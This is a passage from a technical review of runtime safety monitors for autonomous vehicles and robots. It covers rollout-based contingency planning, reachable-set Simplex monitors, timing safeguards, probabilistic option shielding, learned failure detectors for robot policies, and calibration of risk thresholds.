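Most drivers ahead will not brake as hard as they can, and a predictor that knows how likely each behaviour is can be less cautious. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022), in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, use rollouts for this purpose. Their simulated car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. The planner has two learned controllers, a fast one that crosses as quickly as it can and a contingency controller trained to cross differently, which in practice means more slowly. At every time step, the planner works as follows:

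1. It draws a behaviour for each oncoming driver from its current belief, which is a probability distribution based on what it has observed so far.
2. It simulates a controller among drivers who behave this way, and records 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
3. It repeats this M times for each controller and averages the results.
4. It runs the controller with the lowest average for one step, observes the traffic and updates the belief.

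In symbols, the estimated probability that controller π fails is

P(fail | π) ≈ (1/M) Σ C(π, μ_i)

where μ_i is the i-th draw of driver behaviours and C is the recorded 1 or 0.

The belief in this system initially treats each oncoming driver as equally likely to be aggressive or cooperative. An aggressive driver goes through the junction regardless, while a cooperative one slows down when the turning car comes close. The planner compares the driver's speed with the speed that each behaviour would produce, and discards a behaviour if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose that crossing now is safe in front of a cooperative driver but causes a crash in front of an aggressive one. About half the rollouts end in a collision at first, but none do after the driver slows enough to rule out aggression.

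Lecerf and colleagues trained both controllers only among aggressive drivers, then tested them on 200 combinations of aggressive and cooperative drivers. They also trained the contingency controller in two ways. In the second, half of the training drives started from situations the fast controller had reached before the junction, so that the contingency controller would learn to take over partway through a drive.

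| Controller | Drives without a failure | Average score of successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Fast controller alone | 49.6% | −1.200 |
| Contingency controller alone, ordinary training | 88.5% | −1.500 |
| Contingency controller alone, takeover training | 95.4% | −1.466 |
| Planner with both, ordinary training | 89.0% | −1.380 |
| Planner with both, takeover training | 100% | −1.238 |

Each time step deducts 0.1 points, so the fast controller took about 12 steps to cross and the best planner about 12.4. The planner avoided all the collisions and was only slightly slower. But with ordinary training, its success rate was only half a percentage point above that of the contingency controller alone. Predicting that one controller will fail helps little if the other can't handle the situation either.

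The fast controller's poor result also shows that cooperative drivers can be dangerous. They slow down without ever stopping completely, and Lecerf and colleagues point out that a driver who slows too much may also cause a collision. A controller trained only with drivers who speed through has not been trained on this behavior.

The perfect score depends on a favourable test, because the planner's simulator contained the same two kinds of driver as the test. A real driver might hesitate and then accelerate, which no rollout would include. If a driver's speed matches neither behaviour, the update rule discards both and leaves nothing to sample. Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction of other drivers is simple and that a better one would make the planner more robust. Each rollout also runs one controller to the end of the drive, although the real planner may switch at the next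 step, so the estimates can overstate the risk of continuing for one more step.

Even with a perfect simulator, a small number of rollouts says little about small risks. Suppose that 20 independent rollouts of "accelerate" all end safely. If the true probability of failure is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A controller that fails 13.9% of the time has a 5% chance of producing 20 clean rollouts in a row. After 20 clean rollouts, the planner can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 13.9%. It would need 299 clean rollouts to bring this limit below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%, for each option at each decision. Picking the controller with the lowest estimated failure rate also adds bias, because that controller may have had a lucky sample.

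Rare behaviour causes most of the difficulty. If one driver in a hundred does something that makes "accelerate" fatal, 20 rollouts will include no such driver 82% of the time.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state that the vehicles could enter over a fixed period, called the horizon. The designer sets limits on each uncertain quantity, such as how hard another car can brake, and the predictor computes the set from those limits. The set covers rare behaviour within the limits without the predictor having to sample it.

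For the two cars, suppose the rear car holds its speed and the front car may brake at any rate up to 6 metres per second squared. After t seconds the gap lies between 8 − 3t² and 8 metres. The lower limit reaches zero after 1.63 seconds, so a predictor with a two-second horizon classifies "hold speed" as possibly unsafe. A predictor with a one-second horizon classifies it as safe, because at least 5 metres remain after one second. But if the front car brakes fully, by the end of that second the rear car can no longer stop in time to avoid a crash.

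For a vehicle that steers, the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute. Predictors therefore compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. If this larger set does not touch an obstacle, the exact set cannot either, so the predictor misses no failures as long as the model and its limits are correct. If the larger set does touch an obstacle, the alarm may be false, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

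Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a Simplex monitor on this principle for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale self-driving racing car. Twenty times a second, the monitor takes the command that the high-performance controller has just issued and assumes that the car will hold it for one second. It splits that second into ten steps and, for each step, computes a box that contains the car's possible states. It does the same for the other cars. If any of the first car's boxes overlaps another car's box, a track wall or a fixed obstacle, the monitor switches control to the fallback.

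The monitor has 25 milliseconds for this. If time remains after the first pass, it halves the step size and repeats the calculation with twice as many boxes. The smaller boxes fit the car's motion more tightly and cause fewer false alarms. Before each new pass, the monitor estimates how long the pass will take and stops if too little time is left. It never bases a verdict on an unfinished pass, because a collision could be in the part it has not checked.

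The monitor predicts what will happen if the car keeps repeating its current command, but a controller running an option will change its commands as the situation develops. Predicting the whole option would mean simulating the controller along with the car. Musau and colleagues leave this for future work, noting that for a controller that steers from camera images, the predictor would have to generate the images the camera would capture.

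They also assume that the other cars keep their speed and direction. If the two cars from the earlier example were on this track, the monitor would make the same mistake as the simple extrapolation. It can account for errors in measuring another car's speed, but not for a driver deciding to brake.

In simulation, Musau and colleagues tested three low-level controllers at three speeds, with two or three opponents, and with and without obstacles. Each combination had five one-minute runs. Adding up their results for each controller gives the following totals:

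| Low-level controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit, which follows a fixed line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender, which steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor worked very well for pure pursuit, which ignores obstacles on its line, and prevented most of the network's collisions. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the disparity extender, but by this count they rose. All ten collisions happened in races at the lowest speed with two opponents, where every monitored run ended in a collision and no unmonitored run did. Musau and colleagues do not explain this result. The fallback controller might be responsible. It is a slower version of the disparity extender that drives at no more than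 0.3 metres per second and stops close to obstacles, while the opponents drive at 0.5 metres per second.

Musau and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the computation of the reachable set, not the whole monitored car, because they did not verify the fallback. In later runs, they removed every collision by making the horizon much longer, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

### Missed deadlines

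A correct verdict may be useless if it arrives late. Musau and colleagues found that checks with the 25-millisecond budget averaged about 10 milliseconds on the small car's own computer, and at most 0.03% overran. On the laptop that ran the simulations, the checks averaged about 15 milliseconds, and between 2% and 3% overran. Most of these overruns were harmless, because the longest checks took about 28 milliseconds and the next command was not due for 50. But both computers ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will finish.

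The times on the car were also short because the real track was so narrow that the monitor judged many commands unsafe, and a pass ends as soon as it finds an overlap. Confirming that a command is safe takes longer because the monitor has to check every box, so the same monitor could need more time on an open road than these figures suggest.

Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, concentrate on timing. They run the monitor on a separate processor with a real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks on schedule. They also add what they call a time safeguard, which reports a fault if the time since the monitor last received a valid planned path exceeds a fixed limit. Without this limit, the car could keep following an old plan after the planner crashed or stalled, because a collision check would have no new path to examine.

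In a comparison of 800 checks, the real-time processor averaged 1.10 milliseconds per check and never took more than 1.20. A much faster desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.53. The real-time processor is the better choice for a safety monitor because a designer has to plan for the slowest check.

However, these checks are much simpler than computing a reachable set. They test whether the car could physically follow the path, given limits on its acceleration and how sharply it can turn, and compute a penalty for things like straying from the lane. Moller and colleagues left out collision checks based on reachability because the processor was too limited. The prototype has no fallback yet. In tests on recorded paths, it logged artificial delays correctly but did not act on them. The results show that a monitor can keep to a strict schedule, but not that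 it can do so while computing reachable sets.

### Beyond a short horizon

A longer horizon produces larger boxes, because each box has to contain all the uncertainty of the one before. Musau and colleagues measured how quickly this growth makes a monitor unusable. In more than 6,000 one-minute simulations, they widened the limits on the constants in the car's equations of motion and recorded how often the monitor let the neural network drive. They did this both with the car's exact position and with a position estimated from its sensors, for which the monitor had to check every position that the estimate allowed.

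| Uncertainty in the constants | Network drives, exact position | Network drives, estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Between the first and last rows, the total area of the boxes grew about 16-fold with the exact position and about 240-fold with the estimated one. At 45% uncertainty and an estimated position, the network rarely drives, so it is of little use, although the monitor's verdicts are still formally correct. A designer who widens the limits for safety can therefore lose most of the system's performance, but narrowing them to recover it may exclude conditions that actually occur.

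In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) predict over a short horizon and rely on a proof for the longer term. Before the vehicle is in use, they prove with theorem-proving software that it stays able to reach its next waypoint at a permitted speed if a certain formula holds at every step. The proof applies however long the vehicle drives, and evaluating the formula while driving takes almost no time. The formula describes the waypoint relative to the vehicle but not road edges or obstacles, so a reachable set covers those for the near future.

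Small disturbances often violate the formula, and if each violation called a cautious fallback, the vehicle would keep slowing down needlessly. Lin and colleagues therefore call the fallback only when the reachable set touches an obstacle. If the formula fails but the reachable set is clear, the neural controller keeps driving while the monitor searches for nearby states in which both checks would pass and saves them as targets for the fallback. This reduces interventions, but the vehicle may temporarily have no assurance of reaching its waypoint. Both checks assume that the vehicle moves as the model describes, apart from errors within a set tolerance.

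### Giving the planner the same prediction

All these monitors check a command after the planner or controller has chosen it. If the planner does not account for the monitor's criteria, it can keep generating manoeuvres that the monitor then stops. Wang and colleagues use the same measure of safety in both layers.

Wang and colleagues start from the situations they want to avoid and work backwards to find every situation from which another car could force one of these within three seconds, whatever the robot car did. This produces a table with a number V for each situation. V is positive if the robot car can keep out of danger even when the other driver does the worst possible thing, and zero or negative if it can't. The computation is slow, but the designer does it in advance and the car only has to look up the answer. Because the computation grows so quickly with the number of variables,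 they use a table for two cars at a time, with five variables: the relative position in two directions, the robot car's heading and the two speeds.

The planner adds the lowest V among all surrounding cars to its reward, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for its usual goals of speed and lane position. This discourages it from driving into places where other cars could box it in. Once V gets close to zero, the low-level controller uses the same table to look for the command nearest to the planned one that keeps V from falling.

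Wang and colleagues simulated twenty 30-second drives for each design, on a motorway with 100 other cars. With the safety controller in place, adding V to the planner's reward cut the share of time in which the controller intervened from 63.2% to 18.1%. Average speed rose from 21.0 to 22.0 metres per second. The planner made fewer risky manoeuvres, but it lost less time to corrections. Without the safety controller, adding V lowered the average speed from 28.1 to 22.6 metres per second and raised the share of time with at least three seconds to collision from 50% to 96%.

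Using a different measure in each layer worked less well. When the planner used V and the controller used the RSS rules, the controller intervened 57.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two layers kept working against each other.

The guarantee behind V holds if the cars' movements stay within the assumed limits and at least one permitted command exists. With several cars nearby, a command that avoids one may steer towards another, and there may be no command that satisfies the constraints for every pair. The controller then picks the command that violates the constraints least, and the guarantee no longer applies.

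### Contracts between planner and controller

A planner can also go wrong by expecting too much accuracy from its low-level controller. If a drone's planned path clears a wall by 20 centimetres but gusts push it 30 centimetres off that path, it has to abandon the manoeuvre or crash. *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) prevents this with a contract in which the controller guarantees the planner a maximum distance from the planned path.

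Suppose that the controller halves the drone's error at each step, and that wind then adds up to 0.1 metres in either direction:

e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ 0.1

If the error is at most 0.2 metres now, it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres at the next step, and so at every later step. The controller is therefore guaranteed to stay within 0.2 metres. Kögel and colleagues do the same calculation for all the drone's variables at once, using a set of possible errors instead of a single number.

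The planner enlarges every obstacle by the guaranteed distance and plans a path around the enlarged obstacles. It also keeps some speed and control effort in reserve for corrections. The controller's calculation can therefore leave out obstacles, which makes it much faster. If the controller keeps the system within the guaranteed distance of the planned path, the system avoids the real obstacles.

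A single limit on how far the controller may deviate from the plan has to cover the worst conditions, which would close off many narrow passages. Kögel and colleagues therefore give the controller several modes, each with its own limit. Suppose that the disturbance is three times as large at high speed, so that the limit is 0.6 metres in the fast mode and 0.2 metres in the slow mode. If two obstacles leave the drone 1 metre to spare, enlarging each by 0.2 metres for the slow mode leaves 0.6 metres. Enlarging each by 0.6 metres for the fast mode closes the gap. The planner can then choose between flying slowly through the gap and flying fast around it before it commits to either.

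Kögel and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a valid plan at the start, it will always find another when it replans, because it can keep the rest of the old plan and add a step at the end. This requires every plan to end in a state that the drone can safely stay in, such as hovering clear of all obstacles. Disturbances must also remain within the stated limits for the selected mode, and the path must avoid the enlarged obstacles between planning steps as well as at them. The proof also assumes that the obstacles don't move. A car that pulls into the path can make the rest of the old plan invalid, so in traffic the planner needs both a contract about tracking error and a prediction of what other drivers will do.

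The planner must also finish in time. In the simulations, it had half a second to produce each new plan, while the controller issued a command every 0.05 seconds. With a single mode and a horizon of 15 planning steps, the planner took up to 0.4 seconds but found no path around a large obstacle. With 30 steps, it found a path but took up to 60 seconds. With both a fast and a slow mode available, the drone reached its goal by a direct route. In another simulation, it also reached the goal in strong wind that the controller's design did not account for, although the guarantee does not cover that case.

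## Predictions learned from experience

The predictors described so far need equations of motion, a simulator or limits on how other drivers behave. When none of these is available, a monitor can learn from recorded runs how often each option ends badly. This approach needs no transition model (a description of how likely each state is to follow another), but the accuracy of its predictions depends on the quality of the runs and their labels.

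### From one step to a whole option

The probabilistic logic shield of Yang and colleagues computes its safety values from a short program containing rules about what is dangerous and a probability for each uncertain fact. The rules might make a move unsafe if it leads into a cell that holds a pedestrian or is restricted. If the sensors give a 30% chance of a pedestrian in the cell to the left and, independently, a 10% chance that the cell is restricted, moving left is safe with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

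This number covers only the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating is safe at that moment, but the car may be going too fast to stop when the light turns red. A designer could add later steps to the program, but that would again require a transition model and make the calculation much slower.

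Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS) keeps the one-step program and learns the longer-term part. It defines the safety of an option o, started in state s, as

P(safe|s,o) = E[P(safe|s_0,a_0) × P(safe|s_1,a_1) × … × P(safe|s_(T−1),a_(T−1))]

where s_0 is s, T is the number of steps the option lasts and E is the average over all the ways it could unfold. If an option always lasts ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole option is safe with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A step-level shield would return 0.99 every time and never show the 10% risk.

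The same quantity can be written one step at a time:

P(safe|s,o) = E[P(safe|s,a) × (β_o(s′) + (1 − β_o(s′)) × P(safe|s′,o))]

Here a is the option's first action, s′ is the state that follows and β_o(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. The value is the safety of the first step, multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps if the option continues. In the ten-step example, the value is 0.99 for the last step, 0.98 for the last two, and so on back to 0.90 for all ten.

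To calculate the average exactly, the monitor would need to know how likely each s′ is. POS uses temporal-difference learning instead, which adjusts an estimate after each observed step using the estimate for the next state. A safety critic, which can be a table or a neural network, stores the current estimate P̂(safe|s,o). After the option takes action a and reaches s′, the target for the update is

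y = P(safe|s,a) × [β_o(s′) + (1 − β_o(s′)) × P̂(safe|s′,o)]

Suppose the step was safe with probability 0.99, the option did not end, and the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.90. The target is then 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. If the estimate for the current state was 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.95 + 0.1 × (0.891 − 0.95), or about 0.944. More likely next states appear more often in the data, so over many updates the observed steps replace the transition model.

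If every option ends within N steps, the exact recursion has only one solution, and applying it N times reaches that solution from any starting guess. The estimate at an option's final step doesn't depend on any later estimate, so the first application makes it correct, and each further application corrects the estimate one step earlier. The proof does not cover a neural network that learns from a limited number of samples.

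The planner's policy does not appear in the recursion. Once an option has started, its own controller picks the actions and its own rule determines when to stop, so the planner affects only how often each option starts in each state. Developers can therefore train the critic on runs from an old planner, or from one that picks at random, and keep it when they retrain the planner. But if no planner ever started "accelerate" on a crowded roundabout, the critic's value for that case is a guess. Retraining a low-level controller makes the old estimates out of date. Adding a gate that forces hand-backs does too, because the termination probability then depends on the safety predictions.

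The definition also means that the critic's score doesn't account for anything that happens after the option ends. An option that brings a car to a junction at full speed and then ends can score close to 1, even if no option is safe from there. Short options also score better than long ones with the same risk per step. Two five-step options in a row carry as much risk as one ten-step option, but the gate receives a score of 0.95 for each short option and 0.90 for the long one.

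### Tests in a simulated city

The experiments with POS use LogiCity, a simulated grid city where an agent has to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each of four options takes the agent to the next junction in one direction. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The large map has 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that is always off limits, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map is smaller, but the agent has inertia, which is a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move regardless of the one it chose. An agent that waits until it is next to a pedestrian before turning may therefore fail to turn.

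One version of the critic trained on steps collected beforehand, and the other learned online, together with the planner. Each experiment lasted 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the reduction in safety violations over all of training.

| Compared with | Map | Critic trained beforehand | Critic learned online |
|---|---|---|---|
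| Options without a shield | Large | Close to zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Options with a self-adjusting penalty for violations | Large | Close to zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Options with a self-adjusting penalty for violations | Stochastic | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Options with a fixed penalty for violations | Stochastic | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Step-level shield | Stochastic | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

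POS also learned to reach the goal on both maps. On the large map, the planner with a step-level shield had few violations but never learned the task, so its low violation count is weak evidence that the shield prevents them.

On the stochastic map, the comparison with the step-level shield changes two things at once, because POS chooses whole options and also looks further ahead. Options alone probably don't explain the difference, since planners that used options with penalties had at least as many violations as the step-level shield. The pretrained critic has the most impressive results, but it depends on data collected beforehand. On a real robot, collecting that data could cause some of the accidents the critic is meant to prevent.

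The experiments assume correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and a suitable set of options supplied in advance. With exact sensors and these rules, the program gives every step a safety of either 0 or 1. Values in between can come only from chance events such as the inertia. The tests therefore show that the critic can learn where an option leads, but not how well it handles uncertain input, such as an 80% probability of an obstacle from a camera.

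The task is also small. The critic's input is the agent's two coordinates and whether it is school time, so a table for the large map needs fewer than 15,000 entries. A car in traffic has too many combinations of position and speed to list. The rules also count "stop" as safe in every state, much as SHAIL always allows HardBrake. That assumption is reasonable on a grid where nothing runs into a stationary agent, but not on a road. The researchers name more realistic driving simulators as a next step.

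Multiplying the step values also assumes that, given the sequence of states and actions, the safety of each step is independent of the others. In practice, a camera that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If all ten steps in the earlier example depend on a single perception error, they are either all safe or all unsafe, and the option is safe with probability 0.99 instead of 0.90. If the ten possible failures never coincide, the probability is exactly 0.90. So if the step values are correct, the product is at or near the low end of the possible range, and dependence between steps mostly causes false alarms.

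Errors in the step values are more harmful. If the true probability that each step is safe is 0.97 and the program returns 0.99, a ten-step option has about a 0.74 chance of staying safe, while the monitor calculates 0.90.

### Risk from demonstrations and imagined costs

POS needs someone to specify what counts as dangerous. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) instead learns risk from recorded demonstrations that include some safety violations. Its skills are sequences of ten actions, which a neural network compresses into ten numbers. The method labels a state and skill pair as dangerous if a violation follows within the next ten steps.

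The other examples can't all be labelled safe, because a robot that is about to fall may take eleven steps to hit the ground. Zhang and Guo therefore use positive-unlabelled learning, which treats these examples as a mixture of safe and dangerous ones. The method estimates the share of dangerous examples and corrects the training loss for it, so that the classifier doesn't learn to call every unlabelled example safe.

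The planner then uses the predicted risk to choose a skill. It draws 512 candidates, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, draws 512 more from a distribution fitted to those 64, and repeats this for six rounds. This is similar to the rule that picks the option with the lowest predicted risk, but the planner searches a continuous range of skills. The planner's own preferences affect the choice only through the first set of candidates.

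Zhang and Guo tested their method on four simulated robots, where a violation meant that the robot toppled over or its head hit the ground. They measured reward per time step divided by the number of violations. Their method had the highest ratio on three robots, although its lead on the humanoid was only 0.72 to 0.71. Each result averages only three runs. The ratio mixes reward with safety, so a method can improve its score by earning more reward without reducing violations. Versions without the repeated search or without the risk predictor did worse on the two robots where Zhang and Guo tried them.

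In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) train a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A high-level policy sets a nearby subgoal, and a low-level policy moves the agent towards it. During training, the world model predicts a few steps of this movement, and a second network estimates whether the predicted state is safe. The low-level policy learns to avoid actions that lead to states estimated to be unsafe.

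The paper's introduction describes checking actions in imagination before executing them, but its algorithm uses the imagined states only in training. After training, the method does not block actions that look dangerous, so it is not a runtime monitor, though it may produce a safer controller.

It also uses a looser definition of safety. Each time step in a dangerous area adds one point, and an episode may accumulate points up to a fixed limit. In a C-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in 88% of episodes and averaged 15.2 points, against a limit of 25. In a harder, W-shaped maze, it succeeded in 35% of episodes and accumulated 183 of the 200 points allowed. Such a limit makes sense if the points represent wear on the robot, but not if they represent time a car spends in the path of other vehicles.

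### Success as a stand-in for safety

Success is often easier to estimate than safety, because developers already record whether a robot completed its task. SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers presented in 2022, is a well-known early example. A language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, and a learned value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the current state. The robot chose the skill with the highest product of the two. SHAIL also multiplies two estimates, preference and safety, but SayCan's value function estimates success instead of safety, so it could give a high score to a robot that is very likely to succeed in fetching a glass but might knock over a child on the way.

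The maze experiments by Gorbov and colleagues show that a controller can be safe without succeeding, and that controllers with similar success rates can differ in safety. In the C-shaped maze, one comparison method's robot mostly stood still, so it never reached the goal and its average safety cost was only 6.8. A predictor of success would reject that controller as if it were dangerous. Three hierarchical methods each succeeded in roughly 90% of episodes in the same maze, but the new method's safety cost was 42% lower than that of a rival with an ordinary penalty for unsafe states. A planner could not have used their success rates to decide which of them to avoid.

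Most recent work on predicting when a robot's controller will fail has the same problem. These predictors learn from task outcomes, so they treat a robot arm that freezes harmlessly and one that drops a dish as the same kind of event.

### Warnings while a controller is running

Many new robot controllers are neural networks that learn from human demonstrations. A generative policy takes camera images and draws a short sequence of future actions at random from a learned distribution. A vision-language-action model also takes a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the microwave". Neither has a simple equation from which a monitor could compute a reachable set, so researchers train separate detectors to recognise a failure as it develops.

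Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, build a failure detector, FIPER, from successful runs only. It combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the camera images are, which FIPER measures by comparing a fixed network with random weights to a second network trained to copy its output on images from successful runs. The copy is accurate for familiar images and poor for unfamiliar ones. The second signal is the entropy of many action sequences drawn from the policy, which measures how widely they scatter. Entropy stays low if the sequences form a few tight groups, as when a good policy may go either left or right around an obstacle. The average distance between sequences could be large in that case, even though the policy is working well.

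FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both exceed limits set from successful runs. Requiring both keeps the detector from raising an alarm every time the robot meets a new object it can handle. When Römer and colleagues let either signal alone raise the alarm, using the same type of limit, the detector caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

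Failure detectors can learn from both successful and failed runs, but a single "failed" label doesn't show when a run went wrong. A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and fail only when it puts the carrot in a bowl. Labelling every moment of that run as failed teaches the detector that the good grasp was a mistake. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares whole runs instead. At each step, its detector computes a failure score from the numbers that the controller's network produces internally just before it outputs an action. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It then finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On two controllers, this method was 19.4 and 18.6 percentage points more accurate than labelling every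 step of a failed run as failed.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) also read the controller's internal state, but focus on conditions that change after training. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the controller again, and use these runs to train the detector and set its alarm limits.

| Detector | Input signal | Training labels | Tasks | Detection result | Timing of the warning |
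|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Unfamiliarity of the images and scatter of the proposed actions | Successful runs only | Sorting, stacking and pushing in simulation; folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots | 78% balanced accuracy | On average 30% of the way through the longest permitted run |
| Hide-and-Seek | Internal state of the controller | One label per run, success or failure | Two simulated sets of household and tabletop tasks; cube and kitchen tasks on a real arm | 71% to 89% balanced accuracy on new tasks in simulation, 91% and 97% on the real arm | Near the point where the failure begins |
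| SAFECAST | Internal state of the controller | One label per run, including altered scenes and instructions | Moving objects in simulation and on a real arm | F1 of 0.75 and 0.87 in simulation, 0.54 and 0.81 on the real arm | Main results give no lead time |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. FIPER scored 78% because it caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. If a robot failed in 5% of 1,000 runs, FIPER would catch about 45 of the 50 failures and interrupt about 330 runs that would have succeeded. A stricter type of limit cut false alarms to 16%, but the detector then caught only 72% of failures and warned 47% of the way through. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of limit that worked best across the same five tasks, so the published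 figures may somewhat overstate FIPER's performance.

New tasks are a harder test for a detector that learns from failures, because the controller may fail at them in new ways. Park and colleagues therefore kept some tasks out of training. With the controller OpenVLA, the detector's balanced accuracy was 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones. With another controller, π0.5, on a different set of simulated tasks, it fell from 85.6% to 71.3%.

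Rajaprakash and colleagues measure F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Changing the training and calibration runs raised F1 above the older detector's in every setting, for example from 0.41 to 0.54 for the controller π0 on the real arm. The π0 result is still too poor to rely on. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 there, because more than half of the runs failed. SAFECAST beat this trivial detector in the other three settings, but by only about 0.04 in two of them.

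A warning also has to leave enough time to act. If the longest permitted run is 60 seconds, FIPER's alarm comes after about 18 seconds on average. This average includes only the failures FIPER caught and doesn't show how long before the damage the alarm came. Hide-and-Seek's alarms come close to the start of the failure, as judged by a language model that watched the recordings. That is early enough for the robot to put down a book that has just begun to slip from its gripper, but probably too late if the arm is already moving quickly towards a person. When late alarms count for less, Hide-and-Seek's score on new tasks with OpenVLA falls from 83.4% to 66.3%.

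Computing time also matters. Hide-and-Seek takes about a millisecond per step. Park and colleagues compared it with a monitor that asks a vision-language model whether the robot is failing. That monitor took 2.3 seconds per step and was less accurate, at 71.2% against 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek.

None of these detection figures shows that an alarm prevents harm. The main experiments with FIPER and SAFECAST compare alarms with the outcomes of runs that nobody interrupted. Rajaprakash and colleagues leave human intervention to future work. Park and colleagues list an additional experiment on steering the controller while it runs, but their main results also concern detection. By contrast, POS and the risk predictor of Zhang and Guo chose between options or skills in simulation, so their violation counts include the effects of those choices.

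The detectors are also better suited to hand-back than to selection. They check a running controller's recent behaviour for signs of trouble, and an option that has not started has no recent behaviour to check. A planner choosing between four options would still need a predictor like the POS critic, and could then use a detector to decide when to take control back.

### Forecasts from the controller's own model

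Some controllers also forecast what will happen if they carry out their plan. A favorable forecast is only weak evidence that the plan is safe, because the same mistake can affect both the plan and the forecast.

Suppose a controller's plan is dangerous in 10% of situations, and a forecaster always approves safe plans. If the forecaster works independently and catches 90% of the dangerous plans, its approval lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1.1%. If it shares most of the controller's mistakes and catches only 20%, its approval lowers the chance to about 8.2%.

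Training can make the overlap worse. A policy trained to minimise the cost that a world model predicts may learn dangerous actions that look harmless because of an error in the model. Those actions would then pass a check that uses the same world model. Gorbov and colleagues keep their imagined sequences short partly because errors build up over longer ones, but a short forecast can still be wrong.

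Tests by Park and colleagues suggest that a controller's confidence can be a poor predictor of failure. They tried to predict failures of the controller OpenVLA from the probabilities it assigned to its own actions. On new tasks, the four versions of this method had a balanced accuracy between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing. Their own detector, which used OpenVLA's internal state but learned from the outcomes of past runs, reached 83.4%.

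If a controller's proposed actions scatter widely, something may well be wrong, but consistent actions are weaker evidence that the controller is working. In FIPER's tests, scatter alone had a balanced accuracy of 74%, but Park and colleagues measured only 59% to 61% for the same signal on new tasks with three vision-language-action models. A controller that is confidently wrong proposes the same bad action every time, so the entropy of its actions is low. FIPER would then not raise an alarm even if the camera images were very unfamiliar, because it requires both high entropy and unfamiliar images.

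Learning from recorded outcomes makes a detector more independent of the controller, even if the detector reads the controller's internal state. It can learn that a certain pattern of activity often comes before a dropped object, whatever the controller predicted. But it cannot recover information that the controller's network has discarded.

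## Setting the threshold and what its guarantee covers

Most monitors compare a predicted risk with a threshold. If the predictions were accurate probabilities, a developer could set the threshold by deciding how much risk to accept. Learned predictors often return scores only loosely related to probabilities, so developers use past runs to set the threshold and to prove a limit on the monitor's errors. The proof covers only one kind of error, and only for runs like the past runs.

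### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often options fail. For example, 20% of the options it gives a 20% risk should fail. Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. If 1% of options fail, a predictor that always returns 1% is calibrated, but no threshold can separate the dangerous options from the safe ones. A badly calibrated predictor can still make a perfect monitor. If it returns 2% for every option that fails and 0.1% for every other option, a threshold of 1% separates them.

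Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, give an example of poor calibration. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, over a plate and must not spill any rice. A world model predicts the result of the next 16 actions, and a classifier converts this prediction into a probability of a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a version that used only a camera gave a probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The camera cannot see into the bottle, which was full in half of the training runs, so a calibrated predictor should return about 50% for a motion that would spill rice from any full bottle. A second version, which also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, gave a probability below 20% to only one sequence that caused a spill.

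### Missed failures, false alarms and base rates

Lowering the risk threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The fraction of alarms that are real depends on how often failures happen (the base rate).

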